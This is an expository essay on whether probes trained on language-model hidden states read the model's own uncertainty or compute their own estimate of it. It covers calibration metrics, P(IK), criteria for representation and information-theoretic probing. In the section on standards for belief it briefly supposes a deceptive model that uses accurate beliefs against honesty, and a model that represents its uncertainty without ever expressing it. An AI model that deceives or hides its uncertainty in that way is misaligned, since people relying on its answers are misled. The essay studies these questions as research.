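# Confidence from probes: read from the language model or computed by the probe

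## How a probe produces a confidence score, and the argument built on it

A large language model will answer a question whether or not it knows the answer, and the wording of its reply is a poor guide to whether the reply is right. Researchers have therefore looked for a better measure of confidence inside the model. One common method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability that the model's answer is right. The model's weights stay fixed. These probes are often well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers they score at 0.7 are right. It is less clear whether the score is the model's own confidence or the probe's estimate about the model.

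In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked the chatbot BlenderBot trivia questions and trained a classifier on its activations to predict which replies were right. When asked which German state Kiel and Lübeck are in, the chatbot put Kiel in Bavaria and Lübeck in Lower Saxony. Both are in Schleswig-Holstein, but the classifier gave the reply a 0.707 chance of being right.

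The classifier may have detected an internal state of the chatbot that amounts to being fairly sure, wrongly in this case. Or there may have been no such state. The activations carry a good deal of information about the question, so the classifier may have learned from its 50,000 graded replies that the chatbot tends to do well on questions of this form. It gave 0.742 to a correct reply about which US state Las Vegas is in. Good calibration is consistent with both explanations. Mielke and colleagues also trained BERT, a separate language model, to make the same prediction from the words alone, without access to BlenderBot's activations. Its calibration error was 0.016, against 0.018 for the classifier. They still thought the classifier used something beyond surface wording, because the questions it scored highest had no obvious pattern in common.

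### From hidden states to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last token of a question can therefore depend on the whole question but not on the answer, which the model has not yet written.

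The recipe for a correctness probe is short:

1. Put a large set of questions with known answers to the model and record its replies.
2. Grade each reply, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. For each question, save the hidden state **h** at a chosen layer and token position.
4. Fit the formula p = sigmoid(**w**·**h** + b) to the grades.
5. Test the fitted formula on questions that played no part in the fitting.

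In step 4, **w** holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, **w**·**h** is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any sum z into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Training adjusts **w** and b to make the average penalty small, where the penalty for an output p is −log p if the reply is right and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong. The penalty is large when p is near 1 for a wrong reply or near 0 for a right one. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 numbers.

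*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) used this method with 1,800 questions in each of three domains, 60% for training and 40% for testing, and fitted a separate probe at every eighth layer. The middle layers, roughly 16 to 24, gave the best-calibrated scores. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) computed the score differently. It took the average hidden state for questions the model got right, subtracted the average for questions it got wrong, and scored each new question by how far its hidden state lay along that direction. These scores rank questions but are not probabilities. The study set aside 10,000 trivia questions only for choosing the layer, so that this choice would not inflate the later test results.

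The training set must contain some wrong answers from the model. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) point out in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that if the model gets everything right, the probe has no failures to learn from. They expect this to become a practical problem as models master the available question sets. To avoid it, they damage a copy of the model until it makes mistakes, train the probe on the copy, and then apply the probe to the original.

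### Three ways to measure a score

Suppose a model answers ten questions, getting four of the first five right and two of the last five. The table gives three possible sets of scores for these ten answers.

| Scores | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for the first five, 0.4 for the last five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 for the first five, 0.8 for the last five | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

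Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score. In each bin it takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

In the first row, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time and those with a score of 0.4 are right 40% of the time, so the error is zero. In the third row, the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.4, which average to 0.3.

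AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. With the first row's scores, the right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and has the lower score in 2. Counting a tie as half a win gives 17/24, or 0.71. The third row has the same AUROC because its scores put the answers in the same order.

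The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, (1/N) Σ (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better. It depends on both the order and the scale of the scores, so it differs across all three rows.

The second row is the one to remember when reading papers in this field. A scorer that gives every answer the model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated and useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this complaint about studies that report calibration error alone. BlenderBot was right on only about 5% of the trivia questions, so a classifier could get a low calibration error there just by giving nearly everything a low score. The binning matters too. With twenty bins the error of Mielke and colleagues'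 classifier was 0.018; with two bins, and the same predictions, it was 0.20. (They measured each gap from the midpoint of the bin, which is a crude stand-in for the average score when the bins are wide.)

In real data too, a probe can improve the scale of confidence scores without improving their order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained to forecast news events and output a probability with each forecast. When the model gave a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. A probe on its hidden states had about half the calibration error of the model's own probabilities, 0.044 against 0.093. But the two had practically the same AUROC, about 0.76, so the probe was no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones.

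### Before the answer and after it

A probe can use the model's hidden state from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or from the end of the answer. The earlier score predicts whether the model will answer correctly, while the later one is closer to a check on the finished answer, since the hidden state can depend on what the model wrote. Kale compared the two in five open models and found that the later scores had lower calibration error at most layers.

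Early scores can still be good. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed models on mathematics and coding problems before any output and got an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings. The scores got worse when the model did more work after the probe was applied. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, was switched from low to high effort, the share of mathematics problems it solved rose from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

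A second distinction concerns what the 0.7 is a probability *of*. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate the chance that one particular answer is right from the share of answers that would be right if the model tried the question endlessly. If the model gets a question right in seven runs out of ten, the ideal score is 0.7 for the question but 1 or 0 for any single answer. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score against single answers equals the Brier score against the success rate plus the variance of the outcomes. Here the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so even a perfect estimate of the success rate, taken before the model answers, has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against single answers, which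 looks mediocre.

### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

Probes are older than today's language models. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what each layer of a neural network contributes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made confidence from inside a language model a research subject of its own in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, which they called P(IK), without reference to any particular answer.

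For each trivia question, the researchers drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data held 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added an extra output, called a "value head", that produced P(IK), the probability of "I know", at the last token of the question. Unlike people who train probes today, they fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, so the hidden states could also change to suit the task. The labels record how often the model answers correctly, which can differ from whether it knows the answer. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

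On new trivia questions, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. The same P(IK), trained only on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing story passages, and its calibration on new tasks was often poor. P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although training had used only bare questions. In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues conceded that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer itself.

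### The standard success

The argument for self-represented uncertainty most naturally starts from a result in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models write out long working before giving a final answer, and along the way they often reach an answer, recheck it and try another route. Zhang and colleagues cut the working into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to pick out and grade the answer in each chunk. They then trained a probe to predict the grade from the reasoning model's last-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token. They trained 24 probes, one for each combination of six open models and four sets of problems, three in mathematics and one in logic.

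They report AUROC above 0.7 and calibration error below 0.1, which holds for most of the probes but not all. One AUROC was 0.67, and six of the 24 calibration errors were between 0.10 and 0.14. The other 18 were between 0.01 and 0.09. Four of the six larger errors came from AIME, a mathematics competition, where the test sets had at most 30 problems, so those estimates are rough. When searching for a good probe, they allowed a small hidden layer, which would let the probe combine activations in more complicated ways, but favoured the smallest of the ten best probes. In 15 of the 24 cases, that was a linear probe.

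Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to stop one model's reasoning as soon as an intermediate answer scored above 0.85. The model generated 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed about the same, at 88.2%. They call the probe's score the model's confidence, and they conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use that information.

### The argument in six premises

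The step from a good probe to a model's own confidence usually takes up no more than a phrase. Sarfati and colleagues write that their probes "read the model's internal state". Hager and colleagues describe probing as a way to extract a model's confidence from its internal representations. Someone who only wants to save tokens can leave the matter there, because a score that predicts correctness does that job wherever it comes from. A claim about what the model itself registers needs more. Written out, the argument runs:

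1. **The hidden state carries information about correctness.** A probe that does well on held-out questions must be getting its information from its input, and the hidden state is its only input.
2. **The probe is too weak to have worked the answer out.** A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights. If that is enough, the model's own layers must have done the difficult part. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose a linear method for this reason, and control tasks, which use random labels, measure how much a probe can learn without such help.
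3. **Correctness stands in for the model's uncertainty.** The training labels record which answers were right. They do not record when the model was unsure, so the argument has to take the one as a proxy for the other.
4. **The information concerns this model and not only the question.** Some questions are hard for nearly every model. Uncertainty of the model's own has to reflect what this particular model can and cannot answer, which was the worry in Kadavath and colleagues' footnote.
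5. **It is one stable state across tasks.** If the model has a general sense of being unsure, the same feature of the hidden state should mark it in trivia, in arithmetic and in code, and should survive a change in the wording of the prompt.
6. **The model uses it.** The state has to make a difference to what the model does, for instance whether it hedges, declines to answer or checks its work. On some accounts of what it takes to represent something, information that plays no part in the model's behaviour does not count.

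The conclusion is that the probe reads the model's own uncertainty. For Kiel and Lübeck, the 0.707 would then be BlenderBot's own confidence, which the classifier only expressed as a number.

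## What it takes for a model to represent its uncertainty

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree depends on how many there are. Similarly, a language model's hidden state may carry information about whether an answer is right, which a researcher can extract with a correctness probe but the model itself doesn't use. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, treat tree rings as a case of representation in a weak sense, where one thing merely varies with another. In the strong sense, a representation helps to explain what a system does, and it does so because of what it represents. To say that a probe reads the model's own uncertainty is to claim representation in the strong sense.

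Carrying information has an exact definition. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. As Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out, the measure is symmetric: fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Representation is not like that. A map represents a city, and the city does not represent the map. So representation has to involve something besides information, and the dispute is over what.

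Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found several definitions of representation in use across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. Many machine-learning researchers count any state that carries information as a representation, and by that standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Others require that the information also be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that some later stage could use. The strictest definition counts only states that causally affect what the system does. A phrase like "the model's own confidence" suggests a state that the model uses, but a probe's accuracy directly shows only that the information is present.

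### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists met this problem before language model researchers. In a typical decoding experiment, people look at pictures in an MRI scanner, which records activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A classifier, usually linear like most correctness probes, then learns to tell from the pattern of activity which kind of picture a person saw. If a classifier can decode some information from a pattern of brain activity, researchers often take this as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method in language processing, reports that researchers in that field similarly say a model has learned the relevant information when the classifier does well.

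Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the rationale for the dictum. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them. If the brain encodes something in a pattern of activity, the pattern must be decodable, because the brain itself has to decode it. To represent something, on this view, is to carry information about it in a format that the rest of the system can use. A linear classifier is a fair model of the rest of the system, since a single neuron can compute something close to a weighted sum of its inputs. The brain could therefore decode whatever a linear classifier can. Premise 2 of the argument from probes, that a linear probe is too weak to have worked out the answer itself, relies on much the same idea, with a language model's later layers in place of later stages of the brain.

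Researchers rarely know which information a classifier uses, even in brain areas they know well. The primary visual cortex, V1, encodes the orientation of lines and edges in columns of cells about 2 mm across in humans. Classifiers can decode orientation from scans of V1, but a voxel is coarser than a column, so they cannot pick up the columns' activity directly. Decoding may work because each voxel happens to contain slightly more columns of one orientation than another. The classifier may instead use biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity from the edges of the picture. Any of these could produce good decoding, but the last two have little to do with the code that the brain uses for orientation. So although V1 does represent orientation, successful decoding does not show that the classifier uses that representation.

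Researchers already distrusted non-linear classifiers because a powerful enough one can extract almost anything. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy". A linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, whether or not the brain uses that difference.

Some of this is specific to brain scanners. A 3 mm voxel averages over roughly 630,000 neurons, according to Gessell and colleagues, whereas someone who probes a language model has every activation exactly. But probes on language models are just as greedy as brain decoders. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers allows an enormous range of weighted sums, and training the probe finds one that separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of why it separates them.

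The dictum fails even when restricted to very good decoding, as an example from the visual system shows. Most cells in the area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Yet Seymour and colleagues, whose results Ritchie and colleagues cite, decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Similarly, the layer with the best correctness probe may not be the layer where a model represents its confidence, if it does so anywhere. Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that it is absent. Recordings from single neurons show that certain face areas in the macaque brain strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity from scans of those areas.

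Another defence of the dictum links decoding to behaviour. Williams and colleagues scanned people while they judged shapes, and could decode the shape category from two parts of the visual system. In one of these, the lateral occipital cortex, the category was decodable only when people answered correctly, which suggests that only this area's information drove the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept such links as useful evidence but not as sufficient. A region's information can predict behaviour because it correlates with what the brain uses, even if it is in a format that the brain cannot use. They would find it more convincing if a decoded quantity fitted a worked-out model of how people decide. In two studies of this sort, people responded faster when the brain pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

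Predicting behaviour is even weaker evidence that a model represents its confidence when the probe is a correctness probe. These probes predict behaviour by construction, because their training labels record whether the model answered correctly. But confidence doesn't produce correct answers. Hedging, declining to answer or going back to check would be more relevant behaviour, and the usual labels don't record any of it.

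### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. It does if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a particular activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

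If a probe's average penalty on new examples is low enough, the hidden state contains information about the property. To test whether the model uses that information, the experimenter reduces it while leaving everything else in the hidden state unchanged, then checks whether the output gets worse. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. A plausible probe should be linear and no larger than necessary, though she treats both limits as provisional.

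The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural moves these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may do worse at the task, but the experimenter has disturbed something else.

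To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects the model's hidden state and checks whether its output improves. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, one would shift the hidden state until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more acceptable.

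This test is hard to apply to confidence. If the task is only to answer trivia questions, the model may not use a confidence state, and removing it would leave the answers unchanged. The test needs a task in which being unsure should affect the output, such as one where the model may say "I don't know". It is also hard to remove confidence alone, because it tends to vary with a question's topic, its difficulty and the familiarity of the names in it. Removing a confidence signal could easily disrupt the model's processing of the question as well, and a rise in "I don't know" answers would then be weak evidence that the model had been using its confidence.

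Yetman objects to tying representation to a task. A map of Toronto that explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre also explains how they get between other points in the city. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary. For confidence, tying representation to this broader range of behaviour is more natural than tying it to a task. A state that made a model decline trivia questions, but had no effect on whether it double-checked a sum or qualified a medical answer, would be an odd candidate for a representation of the model's uncertainty.

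### How a confidence state could be wrong

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Bare information in this sense cannot be wrong. Gessell and colleagues contrast measles spots with a fuel gauge. If Tommy does not have measles, the spots on his face did not mean measles. But a gauge can wrongly indicate fuel in an empty tank, because its needle is supposed to indicate the fuel level.

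Baker and colleagues make the same point with electrical outlets that look like faces. Suppose a brain area responds identically to faces and to such outlets. If we consider only the information its response carries, the area perfectly detects things that are either faces or face-like outlets. Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume that its function is to detect faces. Similarly, a language model might have a state that is high both for questions it can answer and for questions that merely mention famous names. This state would perfectly indicate "answerable or famous", and would be a faulty indicator of confidence only if the model used it as one, for example by answering without a hedge whenever the state was high.

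Such a state could be wrong about either whether an answer is true or how reliably the model answers the question. In the first case, the state would be a degree of belief, and a high value for "Kiel is in Bavaria" would be a poor one because the claim is false. A single wrong answer doesn't show that a value of 0.7 is mistaken, though. Unless the value is near 0 or 1, the error shows up only over many questions. In the second case, a value of 0.9 for a question that the model answers correctly on two tries out of ten would misrepresent the model's ability, even on a try that happened to succeed. A model could be right about one of these and wrong about the other, and training a probe on grades for single answers does not settle which of the two its score is about.

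A probe's score can also reflect the probe's own mistakes. Suppose a probe gives 0.2 to an answer that is right. The model may have represented itself as unsure, or it may have been sure and the probe misjudged it. Gessell and colleagues note that a classifier can get an item wrong that the person in the scanner got right, and can get an item right that the person got wrong. They also describe a problem with middling outputs, using a classifier that separates cats from dogs by how friendly they are. It will give a middling output for a rabbit, which has much in common with both animals, and for a moderately friendly teddy bear, which has little in common with either, so the output doesn't distinguish the two cases. A probe score of 0.5 is ambiguous in a similar way. The hidden state may mark the model as half sure. Or it may contain nothing that separates right answers from wrong ones on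 this sort of question, in which case the probe falls back on the average and its score reflects the probe's uncertainty about the model.

Harding includes misrepresentation among the criteria because she wants representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that success and failure depend on how the system uses a representation. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost every time, while a driver who keeps to the highways can rely on a map that is wrong about everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose standards for belief come next, find the criterion redundant because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value. These are good reasons not to make misrepresentation a separate criterion, but it is still useful for testing a proposed confidence state. Researchers haven't specified what the state represents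 until they can say which circumstances would make the state itself, rather than the probe, mistaken.

### Standards for belief

Confidence in an answer is a degree of belief, so standards for belief should apply to it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

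*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be largely right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth. For degrees of belief, accuracy is measured with a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually hold. The authors suggest adding claims that no model could know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. For those claims, a sensible confidence state should be near 0.5.

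Most correctness probes are tested only for accuracy, which is weak evidence that they have found truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in a set of examples. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and got high accuracy. Their data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had been trained on some other negations. This shows that the probes had not found truth. They might have found something closer to whether a sentence pairs things that belong together, but Herrmann and Levinstein do not settle this.

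*Coherence* requires the degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. If a probe scores finished answers, its scores for "Kiel is in Bavaria" and "Kiel is in Schleswig-Holstein" should add up to no more than 1, since both cannot be true. A usefully calibrated probe could still give each a score of 0.7, if each type of answer tends to be right about 70% of the time, but the two scores could not both belong to one coherent set of beliefs. This test needs no answer key, so it is useful for questions nobody can grade. Coherence is not enough by itself either, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe would also pass many tests of coherence.

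*Uniformity* requires the same representation, decoded in the same way, across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography would also work on arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this partly on the grounds that researchers would have little use for a state they had to find again for every topic. That practical reason makes uniformity the easiest of the four conditions to dispute as a requirement on what the model itself represents. A model could track its reliability in chemistry and in chess separately and act on both. It would represent its uncertainty in each field but have no general representation of it, and premise 5 of the argument would be false. A later section covers how well real probes transfer between tasks.

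*Use* is close to Harding's criterion of the same name. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was using that state as a belief. They warn that belief is harder to test than grammar. It is easy to predict how making a noun plural should change the next word, but what a model should do with a belief depends on everything else it is doing. A deceptive model, for example, would use an accurate belief in the opposite way from an honest one. Confidence is hard to test for the same reason. A model whose training rewarded an assured tone might represent its uncertainty without ever expressing it, so a search for hedging alone could miss a state that affects how the model weighs a document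 or whether it calls a search tool.

### Three hard cases

Suppose one of the 4,096 entries in a hidden state rises steadily with the model's chance of being right, and the probe puts all its weight on that entry. This is the clearest case of reading confidence from the model, because the probe does little more than set the scale, which it learns from the graded answers.

Suppose also that no later layer responds to this entry, so the model would behave identically if it were always zero. Like a tree ring, the entry then carries information that the model doesn't use. The probe reads that information with little computation of its own, but the entry is not a representation in the strong sense. A very simple readout therefore doesn't prove that the model represents anything. If the later layers do respond to the entry, and the model hedges more when it is low, the same readout from the same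 vector does reveal a confidence state. The two cases differ only in how the later layers use the entry.

A probe can give calibrated confidence even when the hidden state holds only cues to difficulty. Suppose the hidden state encodes the topic of the question but nothing about whether the model can answer it. Half the questions are about American states, where the model is right 80% of the time, and half are about German states, where it is right 30% of the time. A probe will learn to output 0.8 and 0.3, which gives it zero calibration error and an AUROC of 0.75, as good as that of some real probes. But nothing in the model represents that it is bad at German geography. The probe learned this from its training labels, which record whether each of the model's answers was correct.

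This case easily meets Harding's information criterion, because topic carries information about correctness. The model also uses the topic to answer the question, but the case fails as a representation of confidence because this is the wrong kind of use. Removing the topic will make the model name the wrong sort of place, whereas removing a confidence state should change how it hedges or checks.

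Gessell and colleagues describe a similar problem in brain research. A neuroscientist decodes "living" against "non-living" from brain responses to a set of pictures. A colleague who has the same data without the labels notices that all the living things are small and all the others large, and decodes "small" against "large" equally well. An experiment with large animals and small objects could separate the two. Researchers on confidence can likewise collect German questions that the model gets right and American ones that it gets wrong. Gessell and colleagues add that after one property is ruled out, there may always be another that could explain the result. That is true of any experiment, and it is a reason to draw modest conclusions more than a reason to give up.

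This case is harder to judge if the later layers use the cue for hedging, so that the model qualifies its answer whenever the topic is German. The cue then serves as a crude confidence state. It can also be wrong, as when the model knows the answer to a German question. A fuel gauge is similarly indirect, since it measures the height of a float, but people still say that it shows how full the tank is.

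Suppose the hidden state holds only the question, in a form from which the words can be recovered, and the probe contains a copy of the entire language model. The probe recovers the question, runs the copy on it a hundred times, and uses the rate of agreement among the answers as a score. That score might predict correctness very well, but the probe computed it. The hidden state does not represent confidence, since it holds only the question.

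Yet the score is still about this model in particular, since another model's answers would have agreed at a different rate. So a score can be about a model without coming from a state of that model. The case also makes it harder to think of probes as stand-ins for the later layers, because no stand-in could be more faithful than a copy. A copy shows what the model could go on to work out from this point. Harding's limits on linearity and size exclude it, which is sensible if the aim is to find out how much the model has already worked out.

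### If every readout computes something

A sceptic can object that the contrast between reading confidence and computing it is confused, because even a linear probe's weighted sum is a computation. The language model's last layer also takes weighted sums and turns them into probabilities for the next token, yet nobody would conclude that it is not really reading the hidden state. Harding herself holds that a single message carries information only relative to a way of decoding it. On that view, a hidden state contains no confidence until something decodes it, and the probe's way of decoding it is as legitimate as any other.

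The objection is right that every readout involves computation, so "reading" cannot mean readout without it. Baker and colleagues show that whether information is in a usable format therefore always depends on who or what is to use it. For example, an encrypted file represents its contents for whoever has the key. The signals leaving the eye contain what a person needs to recognise a cup, and the person's brain can extract it, but a simple decoder cannot.

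But when the question is about the model, its own later layers have a better claim to decode the hidden state than a probe does. Training fixed the weights of those layers before any researcher fitted a probe. The probe's weights come from a researcher's grades, which the model may never have had access to. Whether the later layers extract anything like the quantity the probe extracts, and whether the model's behaviour depends on it, are therefore factual questions that experiments can investigate.

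The distinction is then one of degree, along two scales that can vary independently. The first is how much computation the probe does, from picking out one entry, through a weighted sum or a small network, to running a copy of the model. The second is how much the model itself relies on the same quantity. Intervening on that quantity can have a large effect on hedging, a slight one, or none, as with the unused coordinate. A probe can do almost no computation and still find something that the model doesn't use. Conversely, a model could store its confidence in a form that its later layers can decode but a linear probe cannot. A probe large enough to recover that confidence would have to compute a great deal, but the confidence would still be the model's own.

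## Information in the hidden state and how easily it can be extracted

Premise 1 of the argument from probes is that the hidden state carries information about whether the answer is right. If information means mutual information, the premise is true, but it is just as true of an untrained model with random weights. A successful probe has to show more than this, and researchers have proposed measures that account for how hard the information is to extract.

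### Why processing cannot add information

Blurring a photograph cannot reveal anything about the scene that the original did not show. The general form of this fact is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A language model with fixed weights computes its hidden state R from a text S alone. The hidden state therefore holds no more information than the text does about any label T that someone attaches to the text (I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)).

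*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) showed that the hidden state also holds no less information about the label than the text does, provided that no two texts produce the same hidden state. Some function then turns each hidden state back into its text. Applying that function is processing too, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities must be equal. Pimentel and colleagues were writing about BERT and grammatical labels such as parts of speech. By this measure, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, and they called the search for syntax there "nonsensical".

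They considered their assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than possible sentences. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of it for decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots. For any two different prompts, the distance between their last-token hidden states is a smooth function of the model's weights. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a negligibly small set of weights. The distance is not zero everywhere, because for every pair of prompts some weights produce different hidden states. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside the small set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no matching hidden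 states. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of one millionth for a match.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the text, using an algorithm that works from left to right and tries tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position. The last one is enough in principle, but they left an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

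### What an unlimited probe measures

Nobody can observe mutual information directly, but a probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average penalty on new examples)

If the ten answers from the first section, six of them right, are typical of all the model's answers, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.97 bits. The probe that gave scores of 0.8 and 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.85 bits, so the hidden states hold at least 0.12 bits of information about correctness. The probe that gave 0.6 to every answer has an average penalty of 0.97 bits, so its result doesn't show that the hidden states hold any.

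The bound gets tighter as the probe's probabilities get closer to the true ones, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. Other researchers had worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of finding structure in the hidden state, but for mutual information there is no difference between the two. However, as probes improve, the bound approaches I(T; S), which depends on the text and the label and not on how the model represents either, so a perfect probe of BERT would measure a property of language.

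To put a probe's result in context, Pimentel and colleagues introduced *control functions*. A control function **c** discards part of what the hidden state contains, and the *gain* is the information lost:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; **c**(R))

The control functions kept a word's identity and discarded its context. In English, BERT's hidden states left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech. Vectors from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, left 0.39 bits. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was thus 0.16 bits, out of 3.61 bits of initial uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. A true gain cannot be negative, so the negative figures reflect probes that had not learned the task equally well from limited data.

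Even with perfect probes, the gain would measure only how much a word's context adds to its identity. For correctness, a control function might keep only the question's topic, and the gain would then be the information that the rest of the question adds. In both cases, the gain would not depend on how the model arranges its hidden states.

### When the label is the model's own correctness

For a single fixed model, the hidden state contains no information about correctness that the question does not. This is true even though BlenderBot's weights help determine whether it answers a question correctly, whereas a word's part of speech does not depend on BERT.

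Suppose the model always writes its most probable next token. The question then determines the answer, and the answer determines the grade. The weights are the same for every question, so they belong to the rule that connects questions to grades, as the answer key does. With C for the grade and Q for the question, H(C | Q) = 0, and the question carries all the information there is about the grade:

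I(C; Q) = H(C)

By the argument above, the hidden state carries as much information as the question. An unlimited probe given only the question could run a copy of the model on it, check the answer against a key and reach an AUROC of 1. It could also recover the question from another model's hidden state and do the same. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers random starting weights, so even an untrained network's hidden states carry full information about which questions a trained model will get right.

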